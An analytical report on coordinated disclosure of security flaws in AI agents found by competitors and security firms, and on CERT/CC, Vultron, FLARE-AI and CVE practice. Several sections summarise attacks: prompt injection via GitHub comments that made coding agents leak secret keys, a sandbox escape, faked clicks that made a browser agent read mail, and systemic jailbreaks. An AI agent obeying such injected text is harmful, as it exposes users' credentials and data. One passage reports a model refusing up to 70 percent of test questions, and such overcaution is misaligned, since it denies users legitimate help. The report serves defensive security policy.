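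Soon after SquareX published, Perplexity disabled the interface without announcing it. Perplexity later confirmed this to Help Net Security and said it had acted out of an "abundance of caution". It worried that the publicity would lead people to try their own attacks, and said that if even one succeeded, "we've still failed our users". SquareX welcomed the change.

SquareX acknowledged that it had no evidence of Perplexity misusing the interface, that its demonstration relied on a person installing the extension, and that a real attacker would need another way in. Perplexity acknowledged that the interface existed and that Comet used it to run local commands. The research described a real capability, which Perplexity then switched off, so it wasn't fake in the ordinary sense. But a video of ransomware made the attack look much easier than it was.

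Whether Comet asked for permission is still unresolved. SquareX told TechRadar that three outside researchers had repeated the attack, which would strongly support its claim if they made their results public. Perplexity also accused SquareX of publishing false research once before. Vendors that come to distrust a security company may take its next report less seriously, which will harm their users if that report is correct.

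SquareX's commercial interest is plain in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, which interrupts its description of the flaw to invite readers to secure their AI browser with SquareX. To its credit, the company also said that other AI browsers used embedded extensions and that it had found this interface only in Comet. Brave's reports included no such comparison.

Similar arguments have followed reports about Anthropic's agents. In July 2026, the security firm Armadin showed how a program already running on a Windows computer could escape the isolated environment where Claude Cowork runs commands, and remove the limits on where it could send data. Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox*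 (2026). The same month, the security firm Manifold showed that any browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's mail, documents and calendar, as Constantin reported.

Both attacks need an earlier foothold, so they should be judged by how much more access they give the attacker. A program running on someone's computer can often read that person's files anyway, so Anthropic's answer to Armadin is reasonable, although security software may find it harder to see activity inside the isolated environment. Manifold's attack would let a browser extension read the user's mail, even if the extension had very limited permissions. Perplexity's objection to SquareX is also weak as a general defence, because a break-in at one company shouldn't give the attacker control of every customer's computer.

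### Bounties without public warnings

Competitors and security companies have a reason to publish the flaws they find, but vendors often have a reason not to. Aonan Guan, an independent researcher, reported one kind of attack to three competing companies, and all three paid for the information without issuing a public warning.

The attack worked on agents that run inside GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can comment on a public project or propose a change to it. Guan, working partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that instructions in a comment or proposed change could make an agent reveal the project's secret keys. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* report the vendors' responses.

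| Agent | First response | Bounty | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Accepted the report | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Closed the report as a known issue | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

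GitHub said both that it knew about the issue and that it couldn't reproduce it. It reopened the report after Guan used GitHub's own code to show that the designers had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then called the problem an "architectural limitation". Guan thinks the other two repairs were also partial. He says the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but this is a well-informed prediction, since he didn't try to defeat the repair completely.

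Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025 and published it on 15 April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three companies had issued an advisory or a CVE identifier. The lack of an advisory matters more for these agents than for a hosted service, because programmers can set a project to keep using an old version. Guan told The Register that he knew of users who had done so and who "may never know they are vulnerable".

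In its answer, Anthropic said that its agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This is a defensible design choice if customers know about it. Documenting it helps people who install the agent later, but existing users have little reason to reread the documentation.

An independent finder can run one attack on several companies' products and publish all the results, which competitors rarely do. Guan has incentives of his own, since his post also mentions press coverage of his earlier work, but he had no reason to favor one of the three companies.

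### Microsoft's report on Claude Code

Two weeks after Guan published, Microsoft reported a flaw to Anthropic in a related product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets the coding agent work on projects stored on GitHub. The action could expose a project's secrets when it read text written by strangers (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic had restricted one of the agent's tools but left another without the same protection. Guan had warned about this kind of gap when he compared blocking individual commands to a game of whack-a-mole.

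Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot competes with Anthropic's agent, reported a flaw in that agent on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it six days later, on 5 May, and Microsoft published the details on 5 June, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*. Users therefore had 31 days to install the fix before attackers could read about the flaw. Anthropic usually waits about that long after a fix before publishing details of flaws in other people's software.

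None of this suggests that Microsoft used the flaw to hurt a competitor. Why it examined Claude Code is harder to determine, and can't be inferred from the dates. Many of the projects that use Anthropic's agent are on GitHub, so Microsoft had a legitimate reason to check it, as Google did with Fortnite on Android. Guan's results, which showed seven weeks earlier that Copilot could leak secrets in a similar way, are also relevant to anyone choosing between the two companies' agents.

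RyotaK, another researcher, had reported a different flaw in the same Anthropic product on 12 January 2026. It let an attacker bypass the check on who could give the agent work. Anthropic fixed it in four days, but more reports arrived the next day, and the repairs continued until April. In mid-February, attackers exploited weaknesses of this kind against Cline, another coding agent.

Anthropic's first fix for RyotaK's report came slightly faster than its fix for Microsoft's, so there is no sign here that it gives priority to large companies. The later repairs took months because there were more problems to solve. A deadline that starts with the first report doesn't suit a case like this, where each repair leads researchers to another weakness.

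### Alt Security and a headline about Anthropic

In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security announced flaws in software that uses MCP, the standard involved in the SquareX dispute. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and gave it to a foundation the next year. Alt had publicly identified five flaws, all of which had fixes. One was in an Amazon Web Services product, three were in a tool that connects AI assistants to stored code, and one was in the open-source AI platform Ruflo. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Alt had privately disclosed dozens of others, many of which were still unfixed.

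Newsweek's headline misleadingly named Anthropic, days after the company's record stock market debut. Noa Hen, who co-founded Alt, said most of the flaws came from how developers had used MCP, not from the standard itself. She didn't blame any particular AI company, and she praised Anthropic for handing over control of MCP. A competitor could get a similarly misleading headline by giving a reporter accurate findings at the right moment and letting the press put the most famous company in it.

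Alt may have found other flaws that vendors haven't fixed. If it publishes flaws only once they have a fix, the five fixes don't show how quickly vendors deal with the rest. The normal process did work in the AWS case. AWS published a security bulletin on 27 October, telling users to upgrade and thanking Yuval Elbar, one of Alt's researchers.

Alt came close to the teasing that CERT/CC advises against when it mentioned dozens of unrepaired flaws. It didn't name the products, and Hen estimates that almost every company now has its own MCP server, so an attacker wouldn't learn which one to examine. But Alt used an AI testing tool to speed up the search after some initial work by hand, and Elbar said it took three days. Other people with similar tools could probably find some of the same flaws without a hint, which is a reason for Alt to give the slow vendors a firm date.

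### Tests that competitors agree on

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more cooperative approach in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. The tests mostly covered the models' behavior. For example, Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users or helped with harmful requests, and OpenAI measured how often Anthropic's models made up facts. OpenAI's attempts to get Claude to ignore its restrictions were the closest the exercise came to security research.

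Anthropic and OpenAI each published some results that favoured the other. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own. OpenAI found that Claude was good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of conflicting ones from users, but refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests.

An agreement like this solves several problems that Brave and SquareX faced. Each company tests the other's product with permission, and neither can time its publication to surprise the other. But the agreement also gives each company a reason to be lenient, because the other is about to publish a report on its models. The two companies also chose the tests themselves, so they could have left out anything neither wanted to discuss.

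The exercise is only a partial model for security flaws. A finding that a model flatters its users doesn't help an attacker, so the companies could publish without waiting for a fix. If they tested each other's browser agents for indirect prompt injection, they would need a disclosure window and would have to decide what to tell other companies whose agents had the same weakness.

A vendor can also publish its own agent's failures. When Anthropic released a trial version of its Chrome agent in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its safety measures and 11.2 percent with them, according to PPC Land. A competitor that later found a successful attack would have struggled to present it as a scandal. However, Anthropic chose the tests itself, and real attackers aren't limited to the 29 scenarios it tested.

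### Comparing the finders

| Type of finder | Case | Days from report to publication | Fix at publication | Finder's interest | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Brave on Comet, August 2025 | 26 | Seemed complete but wasn't | Was building its own agent, and said so | First fix within two days |
| Rival | Brave on Comet, October 2025 | 20 | Not stated | Same | None recorded |
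| Rival | Brave on Fellou | 62 | Not stated | Same | None recorded |
| Rival | Brave on Opera Neon | 9 (Opera published first) | Working | Same | Closed the report by mistake, then fixed the flaw within a day of finding it |
| Rival | Microsoft on Claude Code | 37 | Released 31 days earlier | Sells a competing coding agent | Fixed in six days |
| Interested | SquareX on Comet | 15 | None | Sells browser security, and advertised it in the report | Called the research fake, then disabled the feature |
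| Interested | Alt Security on MCP software | Not given | Released for all five published flaws | Security firm with its own AI testing tool | AWS thanked the researcher; many others hadn't finished repairs |
| Independent | Guan on three coding agents | About six months for Anthropic | Partial | Bounties and publicity | Paid him but issued no advisories |
| Paid auditor | Trail of Bits on Comet | More than four months after the free release | Perplexity published its own account of its changes | Paid by Perplexity, and said so | Commissioned the work |

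The rivals' five reports became public after a median of 26 days, much sooner than Guan's. Four of the five came from Brave, so the sample covers only two companies and is too small to show that rivals rush. The three vendors' customers had no warning during the months Guan waited, so his longer wait doesn't mean he was more careful.

Microsoft's report shows that competitors don't always publish before users have had time to install a fix, and Brave's treatment of Opera shows that they sometimes agree to wait. But these cases can't establish how often competitors behave this way. No rival in the table published without telling the vendor first. Even if the five reports were independent of each other, that result would be consistent with rivals publishing without telling the vendor first up to 45 percent of the time.

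Like the older disputes between software and chip makers, the sample also leaves out any flaws that competitors never made public.

Comparing finders who dealt with the same vendor removes some of the differences between companies. Perplexity worked with Brave, a direct competitor, and with Trail of Bits, which it was paying. It dismissed LayerX's report, took ActiveFence's more seriously once it was published, and accused SquareX of inventing a threat. Perplexity therefore cooperated with a direct rival and was no more receptive to finders that merely sold defences. The quality of the reports may explain much of this. Brave sent a working attack that only required someone to ask for a summary, while SquareX's demonstration required someone to install malware by hand.

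Vendors also rejected or underrated good reports from every type of outside finder. Opera closed Brave's report but reversed its decision after a routine check. GitHub closed Guan's and changed its mind after Guan argued with it. Perplexity rated ActiveFence's too low and changed its mind after ActiveFence published. A first rejection is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is harmless, and a finder whose report is rejected should make sure a person has read it before publishing.

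## What CERT practice offers a coordinator between AI rivals

A neutral third party could probably have settled the dispute between SquareX and Perplexity within days by confirming that the report had arrived and repeating the attack. CERT/CC has long done this for ordinary software, and it now handles some AI flaws too.

### How CERT/CC handles a case

A finder who wants CERT/CC's help fills in a form. Staff check whether the report is correct and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they have no time. If they accept the case, they look for a contact at the vendor, pass on the report and plan publication around CERT/CC's usual 45-day target.

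When the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test the patch if necessary. It also helps warn downstream vendors, which build the flawed product into their own. If the flaw is in a language model, these could include every company whose agent runs on that model. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC sends the vendor and the finder a draft of its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, for comment.

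CERT/CC runs its cases through a website called VINCE, which gives each case a private discussion page. The finder and the vendors can post messages there for everyone in the case, and each vendor can record whether its product is affected. On such a page, SquareX would have seen whether Perplexity had requested access to the document.

A vendor can't prevent publication by staying silent or disputing the finding. If the vendor is silent, CERT/CC tries to alert downstream vendors, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes. CERT/CC also promises in its disclosure policy to post a disputing vendor's statement, even when it disagrees with it. A CERT/CC note on Opera Neon could have included both Opera's 10 percent success rate and Brave's warning about credit cards.

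CERT/CC has the final say over its own note, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time. This freedom matters more when the finder is a competitor, which could go to CERT/CC to look neutral and then publish alone when the agreed date no longer suited it. A coordinator for AI companies would therefore need members to promise in advance to keep to its dates.

### Flaws that several vendors share

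Cases with many vendors are harder because the vendors work at different speeds. If each of four vendors has an independent 80 percent chance of finishing a fix in time, the chance that all four finish is 41 percent. With seven vendors it is 21 percent. A coordinator should therefore expect either to publish most shared flaws while at least one vendor's users are still exposed, or to keep extending the publication date for the slowest vendor.

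Competing vendors can publish together. In January 2024, Trail of Bits described a flaw in graphics chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and CERT/CC issued its advisory the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Exposed to ‘LeftoverLocals’ Attack via Vulnerable AMD, Apple, Qualcomm GPUs*. But Trail of Bits didn't sell chips, so nobody had to worry that it wanted to make competitors look bad.

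CERT/CC published a protocol called Vultron in 2022 for tracking disclosure cases. Its design would let organisations' case-tracking systems update each other, so one coordinator wouldn't have to run every case. Vultron tracks whether each participant has received the report, judged it valid, accepted it for work, deferred it or closed it. It also tracks the embargo, which is the agreement to keep the flaw secret until a certain date. Participants can propose, accept, revise or end an embargo.

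The rest of the record concerns the flaw itself. Each vendor either doesn't know about it, knows, has a fix ready or has deployed the fix. The record also covers whether the public knows, whether exploit code is public and whether attacks have begun. This gives 4 × 8 = 32 possible situations for one vendor and 4⁴ × 8 = 2,048 for four. People can easily lose track of the current situation in email, especially when each company tells the coordinator only about its own product.

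Suppose a company called Alder sells a browser agent and finds an indirect prompt injection that works on the agent of a competitor, Birch. Alder then tests it and finds that it also works on its own agent and those of two more competitors, Cedar and Dogwood. Alder reports the flaw to a coordinator that follows CERT/CC's practice.

| Date (2027) | Event | Vultron record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Alder reports the flaw, with results for all four agents | Only Alder knows; no embargo |
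| 5 February | The coordinator, having repeated the attack, contacts the other three and proposes to publish on 22 March | Embargo proposed |
| 9 February | Birch and Cedar agree to the date; Dogwood doesn't answer | Embargo active; Birch and Cedar have accepted the report |
| 24 February | Alder and Birch update their hosted agents | Fix deployed at Alder and Birch |
| 8 March | The coordinator circulates a draft; Cedar needs to retrain its model and asks for two more weeks | Embargo under revision |
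| 10 March | Alder refuses | Embargo active until 22 March, as before |

Alder has already protected its own users and might gain some of Cedar's if the news comes out on 22 March. Under Vultron, the existing date stands if the participants can't agree on a new one. When participants propose different dates at the start, the earliest applies and the others count as requests to extend it. These defaults produce a quick agreement but favour whoever wants to publish soonest, so a coordinator for competitors should decide on extensions itself.

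The coordinator's decision would still be difficult, because Dogwood's users need a warning and Cedar's need secrecy. It could publish a notice on 22 March that names the affected agents and tells people to switch off the agents' access to mail, but hold back the attack text until 5 April. An attacker might work out the text from that notice, which is why CERT/CC advises against teasing a flaw before disclosing it in full. The choice would be easier if somebody had already used the attack on real users, because under Vultron an observed attack is a reason to end the embargo immediately.

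The record would also help outsiders judge Alder. If Alder had deployed its fix on 20 January, before telling anyone else, the dates would show that it had protected itself first. But Vultron relies on what participants report about themselves. The coordinator could check Alder's account by running the attack on its agent on the day the report arrives.

In a similar real case, researchers presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. One malicious post on a GitHub project could lead to stolen credentials. All three companies released mitigations, but organisations with similar default settings could still be vulnerable.

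### CERT/CC's experience with AI flaws

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023. The team focused on AI systems that American defence and national security organisations use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that after about six months, the team's leaders concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that established security processes were a good foundation. They also found that AI systems' complexity made reports harder to sort and faults harder to diagnose, and that the tools for finding flaws weren't good enough. Lauren McIlvenny, one of the leaders, expected at least 20 percent of the team's structure to change.

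Some of the difficulties predate language models. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later recognised that many of them also apply to AI.

CERT/CC's published cases are better evidence of how well its process works for AI, and the results are mixed. On 16 December 2024, it told OpenAI about a jailbreak of ChatGPT. By 30 January 2025, 45 days later, OpenAI had mitigated the problem and supplied a statement thanking the finder, which Cullen included in CERT/CC's note. The ordinary process worked in this case, which involved one vendor and one hosted product.

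The next case involved most of the industry. CERT/CC's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April 2025, describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on services from competing companies. One began by asking the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario.

| Vendor | Days of notice | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 50 | Yes |
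| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 50 | None |
| Meta | 38 | None |
| X | 17 | None |

Six of the seven vendors therefore have no statement in the public record. This contradicts the note's summary, which mentions statements from "various affected vendors" and changes to their services. Some vendors may have answered privately, so their blank entries don't prove that they ignored CERT/CC. The note also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft.

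The notice periods are a bigger concern for a coordinator between competitors. CERT/CC had no commercial reason to favour anyone, yet X got about a third as much notice as OpenAI. Perhaps nobody had tested X's chatbot earlier, or CERT/CC had trouble finding a contact. If a rival had set these periods, X might reasonably have suspected bias. A coordinator should identify the affected vendors before it contacts the first one, or delay publishing the details about any vendor it notifies late.

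DeepSeek's reply also exposed a problem with CERT/CC's status categories. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek's service as affected, but the vendor entry reads "Not Affected". In the accompanying statement, DeepSeek calls the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. Customers can't tell from the entry whether the attack failed or DeepSeek didn't count it as a vulnerability. For agents, the attack's measured success rate would be more useful than the vendor's label.

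CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker take over someone else's agent, a danger that neither jailbreak case involved. MS-Agent is a framework for building agents, and one of its tools runs commands on the user's computer. The tool blocked commands that matched a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker could evade the list by writing a command differently. An agent that summarised a malicious document could therefore run the attacker's commands.

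CERT/CC notified ModelScope, the project responsible, on 15 January 2026. It received no statement or patch, and published a note on Monday 2 March because day 45 was a Sunday. In the note, CERT/CC advised users to let the agent read only trusted content and to run it in an isolated environment. CERT/CC's method worked here without the vendor's help, but the flaw was in ordinary code and users ran the software themselves, so they could act on the advice. If the vendor of a hosted agent didn't respond, users might have no setting to change.

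CERT/CC handles these cases well enough to suggest that its methods for taking in reports, contacting vendors and publishing flaws carry over to AI, but its authority carries over less well. The statistical evidence that vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC handled them comes from the early 2000s, when CERT/CC had long relationships with the main software companies.

### Proposals for AI flaws

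*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Finders would use standard reports and follow agreed rules for testing, so that vendors can reproduce and sort flaws more easily. Vendors would accept a broad range of reports and offer researchers a safe harbour. A central body would distribute reports to every developer whose system may share a flaw.

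Even finders with good contacts have a strong case for outside help. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests many developers' models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he describes companies that listen but dispute how severe a flaw is, decide alone when to fix it and don't guarantee they will act. A small competitor reporting a flaw could not expect better treatment.

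A group that included many of the same people then built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting flaws in any AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the site doesn't accept because possessing it can be a crime. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 fields are required.

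FLARE-AI turns a finder's answers into a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. The finder can download the report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so an attacker who broke in wouldn't find a collection of unrepaired flaws. The parties still have to negotiate a publication date.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI in consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine experts from AI developers. Security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option. The team hasn't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and lists this as future work.

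A survey of 12 existing flaw-reporting systems found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. It also found that only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. A coordinator between rivals would need to ask that first.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, finders can send a FLARE-AI report to VINCE, where CERT/CC and the AI response team review it and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. McIlvenny points out that someone who finds a problem in one system usually doesn't check the others. The university is promoting a project its own staff helped to build, so the article is good evidence that this reporting route exists but not that it works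 well.

### Existing ways to share flaws

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025, its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The agreement could help a member warn competitors quickly about a shared flaw. But none of the three browser makers whose flaws Brave reported was a member at the time. Because the exchange is private, it also gives customers no way to check how long a company knew about a flaw before repairing it.

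The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, has a different main task from the proposed centre. It coordinates scanning for software flaws, checks the findings and helps to distribute patches. It had begun to receive reports of flaws by July 2026, according to the White House (2026).

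Gold Eagle uses AI to find flaws in software, and its launch announcement doesn't mention flaws in AI agents. It would probably treat the faulty filter in MS-Agent as a software vulnerability. It's less clear whether it would accept a report of a sentence that gets a model to forward someone's mail. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* listed the clearinghouse's governance among the questions the order left open. Competing companies would want to know how it is governed before they sent it reports about each other.

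The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

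The duty covers software sold in the EU and the remote services that the software needs to work. It would probably apply to an AI browser that people install, even if the model runs on the vendor's servers. An agent that exists only as a website may fall outside it. Regulators will also have to decide whether an agent's obedience to hidden text counts as a vulnerability, since a vendor might argue that it is expected behaviour.

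The law puts no corresponding duty on the finder, though it lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily. If Alder learned that criminals were using the flaw against Birch's customers, it wouldn't have to tell anyone. Birch would have to report the attacks within 24 hours of learning about them, so Alder could trigger that deadline by sending Birch good evidence of an attack. This would help users, and Birch would find the evidence hard to ignore.

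### Rules for rival finders

CERT/CC designed its procedure for finders in general, so it has no special rules for competitors. The five rules below address the signs of bias that the economic models predict. Companies already follow parts of them, but the idea of imposing all five on rival finders is inferred from the evidence, not taken from a published proposal.

| Rule | Status | Nearest example |
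|---|---|---|
| Declare commercial interests | Voluntary practice; a duty to declare is an inference | Brave said it was building its own agent |
| Have someone independent repeat the attack before publication | Partly existing practice; a strict requirement is an inference | CERT/CC tries to verify reports; CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits to check its findings |
| Give every vendor the same window | Existing practice at Project Zero | Its fixed deadline applies to Google's products too |
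| Test the finder's own product first | Occasional practice; a requirement is an inference | Intel tested its own chips alongside AMD's |
| Make no commercial use of the report before publication | Partly existing practice; a general ban is an inference | Most Google teams don't see Project Zero's reports early |

Declaring an interest takes little effort and helps readers judge a report's emphasis. The report's claims still need testing, because a finder with a strong financial motive may be right, as the St. Jude case showed. CERT/CC lets finders withhold their names from vendors, but a rival finder should at least tell the coordinator who employs it, and readers should learn this when the report comes out.

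Independent reproduction is probably the most valuable rule, but for agents it requires many attempts. If Alder reports a 2 percent success rate, the coordinator needs 149 tries for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. It should run them before it contacts the vendor, who might otherwise change the agent during the test.

This rule needs an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, because waiting for a perfect reproduction would hurt users. The coordinator could publish a warning with the finder's evidence and state that it hasn't confirmed the success rate.

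A single disclosure window is easy to check but can be unfair when vendors' products differ. Birch can update its hosted agent overnight, while the maker of an installed coding agent has to wait for its users to install the update. The coordinator could set separate windows for hosted and installed agents, as long as it publishes them before any case begins and the finder can't choose between them.

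Alder could use the rule about testing one's own product to delay its report, spending two months "checking its own agent" while it quietly repaired the flaw. A limit of a few days between confirming the flaw and reporting it would prevent this. Alder should be free to protect its users during those days, but it should record when it did so and publish its results with everyone else's.

A ban on commercial use would keep the report away from Alder's sales staff, who could otherwise warn Birch's largest customers in private. It would also rule out trading in Birch's shares. The ban is the hardest rule to enforce because outsiders can't see what employees tell each other. A company could limit access to the report to a few named engineers, keep a log of that access and let the coordinator inspect the log after a complaint.

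A coordinator can't fine a company for breaking these rules, but vendors could give it some power by letting competitors test their agents only if the competitors accept the coordinator's disclosure dates. A competitor that broke an embargo would lose that permission. The coordinator could also announce the violation, which would hurt a company that uses security research to build its reputation.

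### Costs and risks of a shared coordinator

A coordinator needs funding for its tests and staff. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's AI notes. It is also the only sponsor of CVE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A coordinator that depends on one agency is vulnerable to changes in that agency's budget and priorities. Fees from AI companies would spread the risk but give the largest payers influence. If companies committed to their fees several years ahead, it would be harder for one to threaten to withdraw its money during a dispute.

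Large companies could also gain influence by supplying the experts. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in April 2026 that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE programme. They know the technology, so a coordinator should include them. But their employees shouldn't vote on whether a flaw in their own agent is serious, or on when a competitor's flaw becomes public. Small vendors and users would need seats too, since a committee of the four largest developers might agree to delay disclosure of each other's flaws indefinitely.

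The objection about delay is partly right. In the invented case, the coordinator spent four days on the attack before Birch heard of it, and Project Zero stopped sharing reports widely partly because sharing had slowed patches. A finder should report directly to the vendor when the flaw is in one product and the vendor responds. The extra days are easier to justify when several vendors share the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond, or the two sides dispute the facts. CERT/CC recommends asking a neutral third party when a case departs from the planned date.

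Competition law is less of an obstacle to disclosure between rivals than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. An agreement between competitors to keep flaws secret, or to stop testing each other's agents, would be much harder to defend because it would harm their customers. Companies would be safer sending repair schedules only to the coordinator and letting it choose the disclosure date, since a schedule can reveal when a product will launch.

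Leaks are the most serious risk. If each company in an embargo has a 2 percent chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent with four companies and 33 percent with 20. A flaw can leak without bad faith. The companies handling the Spectre and Meltdown flaws planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to publish on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to work out why.

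CERT/CC may share details before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. Among AI competitors, this would give some companies an attack on a rival's product that they don't need to see. For hosted agents, the coordinator can avoid much of this problem by testing the attack itself and sending the attack text only to companies whose agents are vulnerable. Each of those companies has its own users to protect, so it has a strong reason to keep the text secret until it fixes its agent. That reason is weaker after the fix, so the coordinator should most closely watch the companies that fix their agents first.

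## What CVE practice offers for recording flaws in AI agents

A coordinator can help competing companies repair a flaw and announce it, but customers also need a permanent record of which products had the flaw and when. For ordinary software, that record is usually an entry in the CVE catalogue. The catalogue covers AI agents unevenly, largely because a vendor often decides whether a flaw in its own product gets an entry.

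### Who assigns a CVE identifier

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counts nearly 500. Many are vendors that cover only their own products, while others are researchers, coordinators or bounty companies. Organisations called Roots supervise them. The nonprofit MITRE is a top-level Root and a "CNA of last resort", which assigns identifiers when no other CNA will.

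The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign an identifier to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor. If that CNA declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public.

| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The flaw is secret and the vendor says it isn't a vulnerability | The finder can open a dispute |
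| The flaw is secret and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't number it | The finder can ask a CNA of last resort, or assign the number itself if it is a CNA with suitable scope |
| The flaw is public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA number it |

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The tent attack fits this definition because it exposes the user's bank statements. CNAs may not base a decision about assigning a CVE ID solely on whether the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* were less favorable to hosted services and required CNAs to ask whether customers could install or control the software. Today, a record that covers only hosted services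 carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

### When the vendor judges its own product

A vendor that is a CNA knows its product better than anyone, but it also has a reason to avoid a public record of its mistakes. Some refusals to assign an identifier are sensible. Stenberg, whose project curl is a CNA, explains in *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se) that curl has about 30 billion installations, so every identifier creates work for many security teams. The project therefore doesn't assign identifiers to flaws it thinks nobody could exploit in practice.

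One finder disagreed and appealed to MITRE on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons, asked again in May and June, and got much the same answer each time. On 24 June, 134 days after the appeal, MITRE ruled for curl. The CVE Program's first dispute policy (2022) allowed a further appeal to a council of Roots, but MITRE told this finder that its decision was final.

Another appeal went against the vendor. The CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, discussed an anonymised case in which a vendor didn't accept that a reported flaw was a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE and eventually published the record itself. A vendor's refusal is therefore not always final, though two cases can't show how often appeals succeed.

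MITRE's Alec Summers told CyberScoop that the dispute process helps stop vendors from hiding flaws. It works only for finders who are prepared to wait, because when a vendor won't assign an identifier, MITRE puts the dispute in the same queue as every other request. Board members said that the 72-hour limit starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

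These rules give a frustrated finder a reason to publish early, because a Root has to rule on a public flaw if the vendor won't assign it a CVE ID. A rival finder may already have commercial reasons to publish early. A faster appeal for unpublished flaws would remove the incentive that the rules create.

The appeal may also go to a company that sells its own products. Red Hat, a software vendor, is a Root that rules on disputes about the CNAs it supervises, although the losing side can appeal to MITRE. MITRE has no commercial interest, but it decided the curl case from material the two sides submitted. Such material may not be enough to settle a dispute about an agent, because two honest testers can get different results from the same attack. A coordinator that had run the attack itself could give MITRE better evidence.

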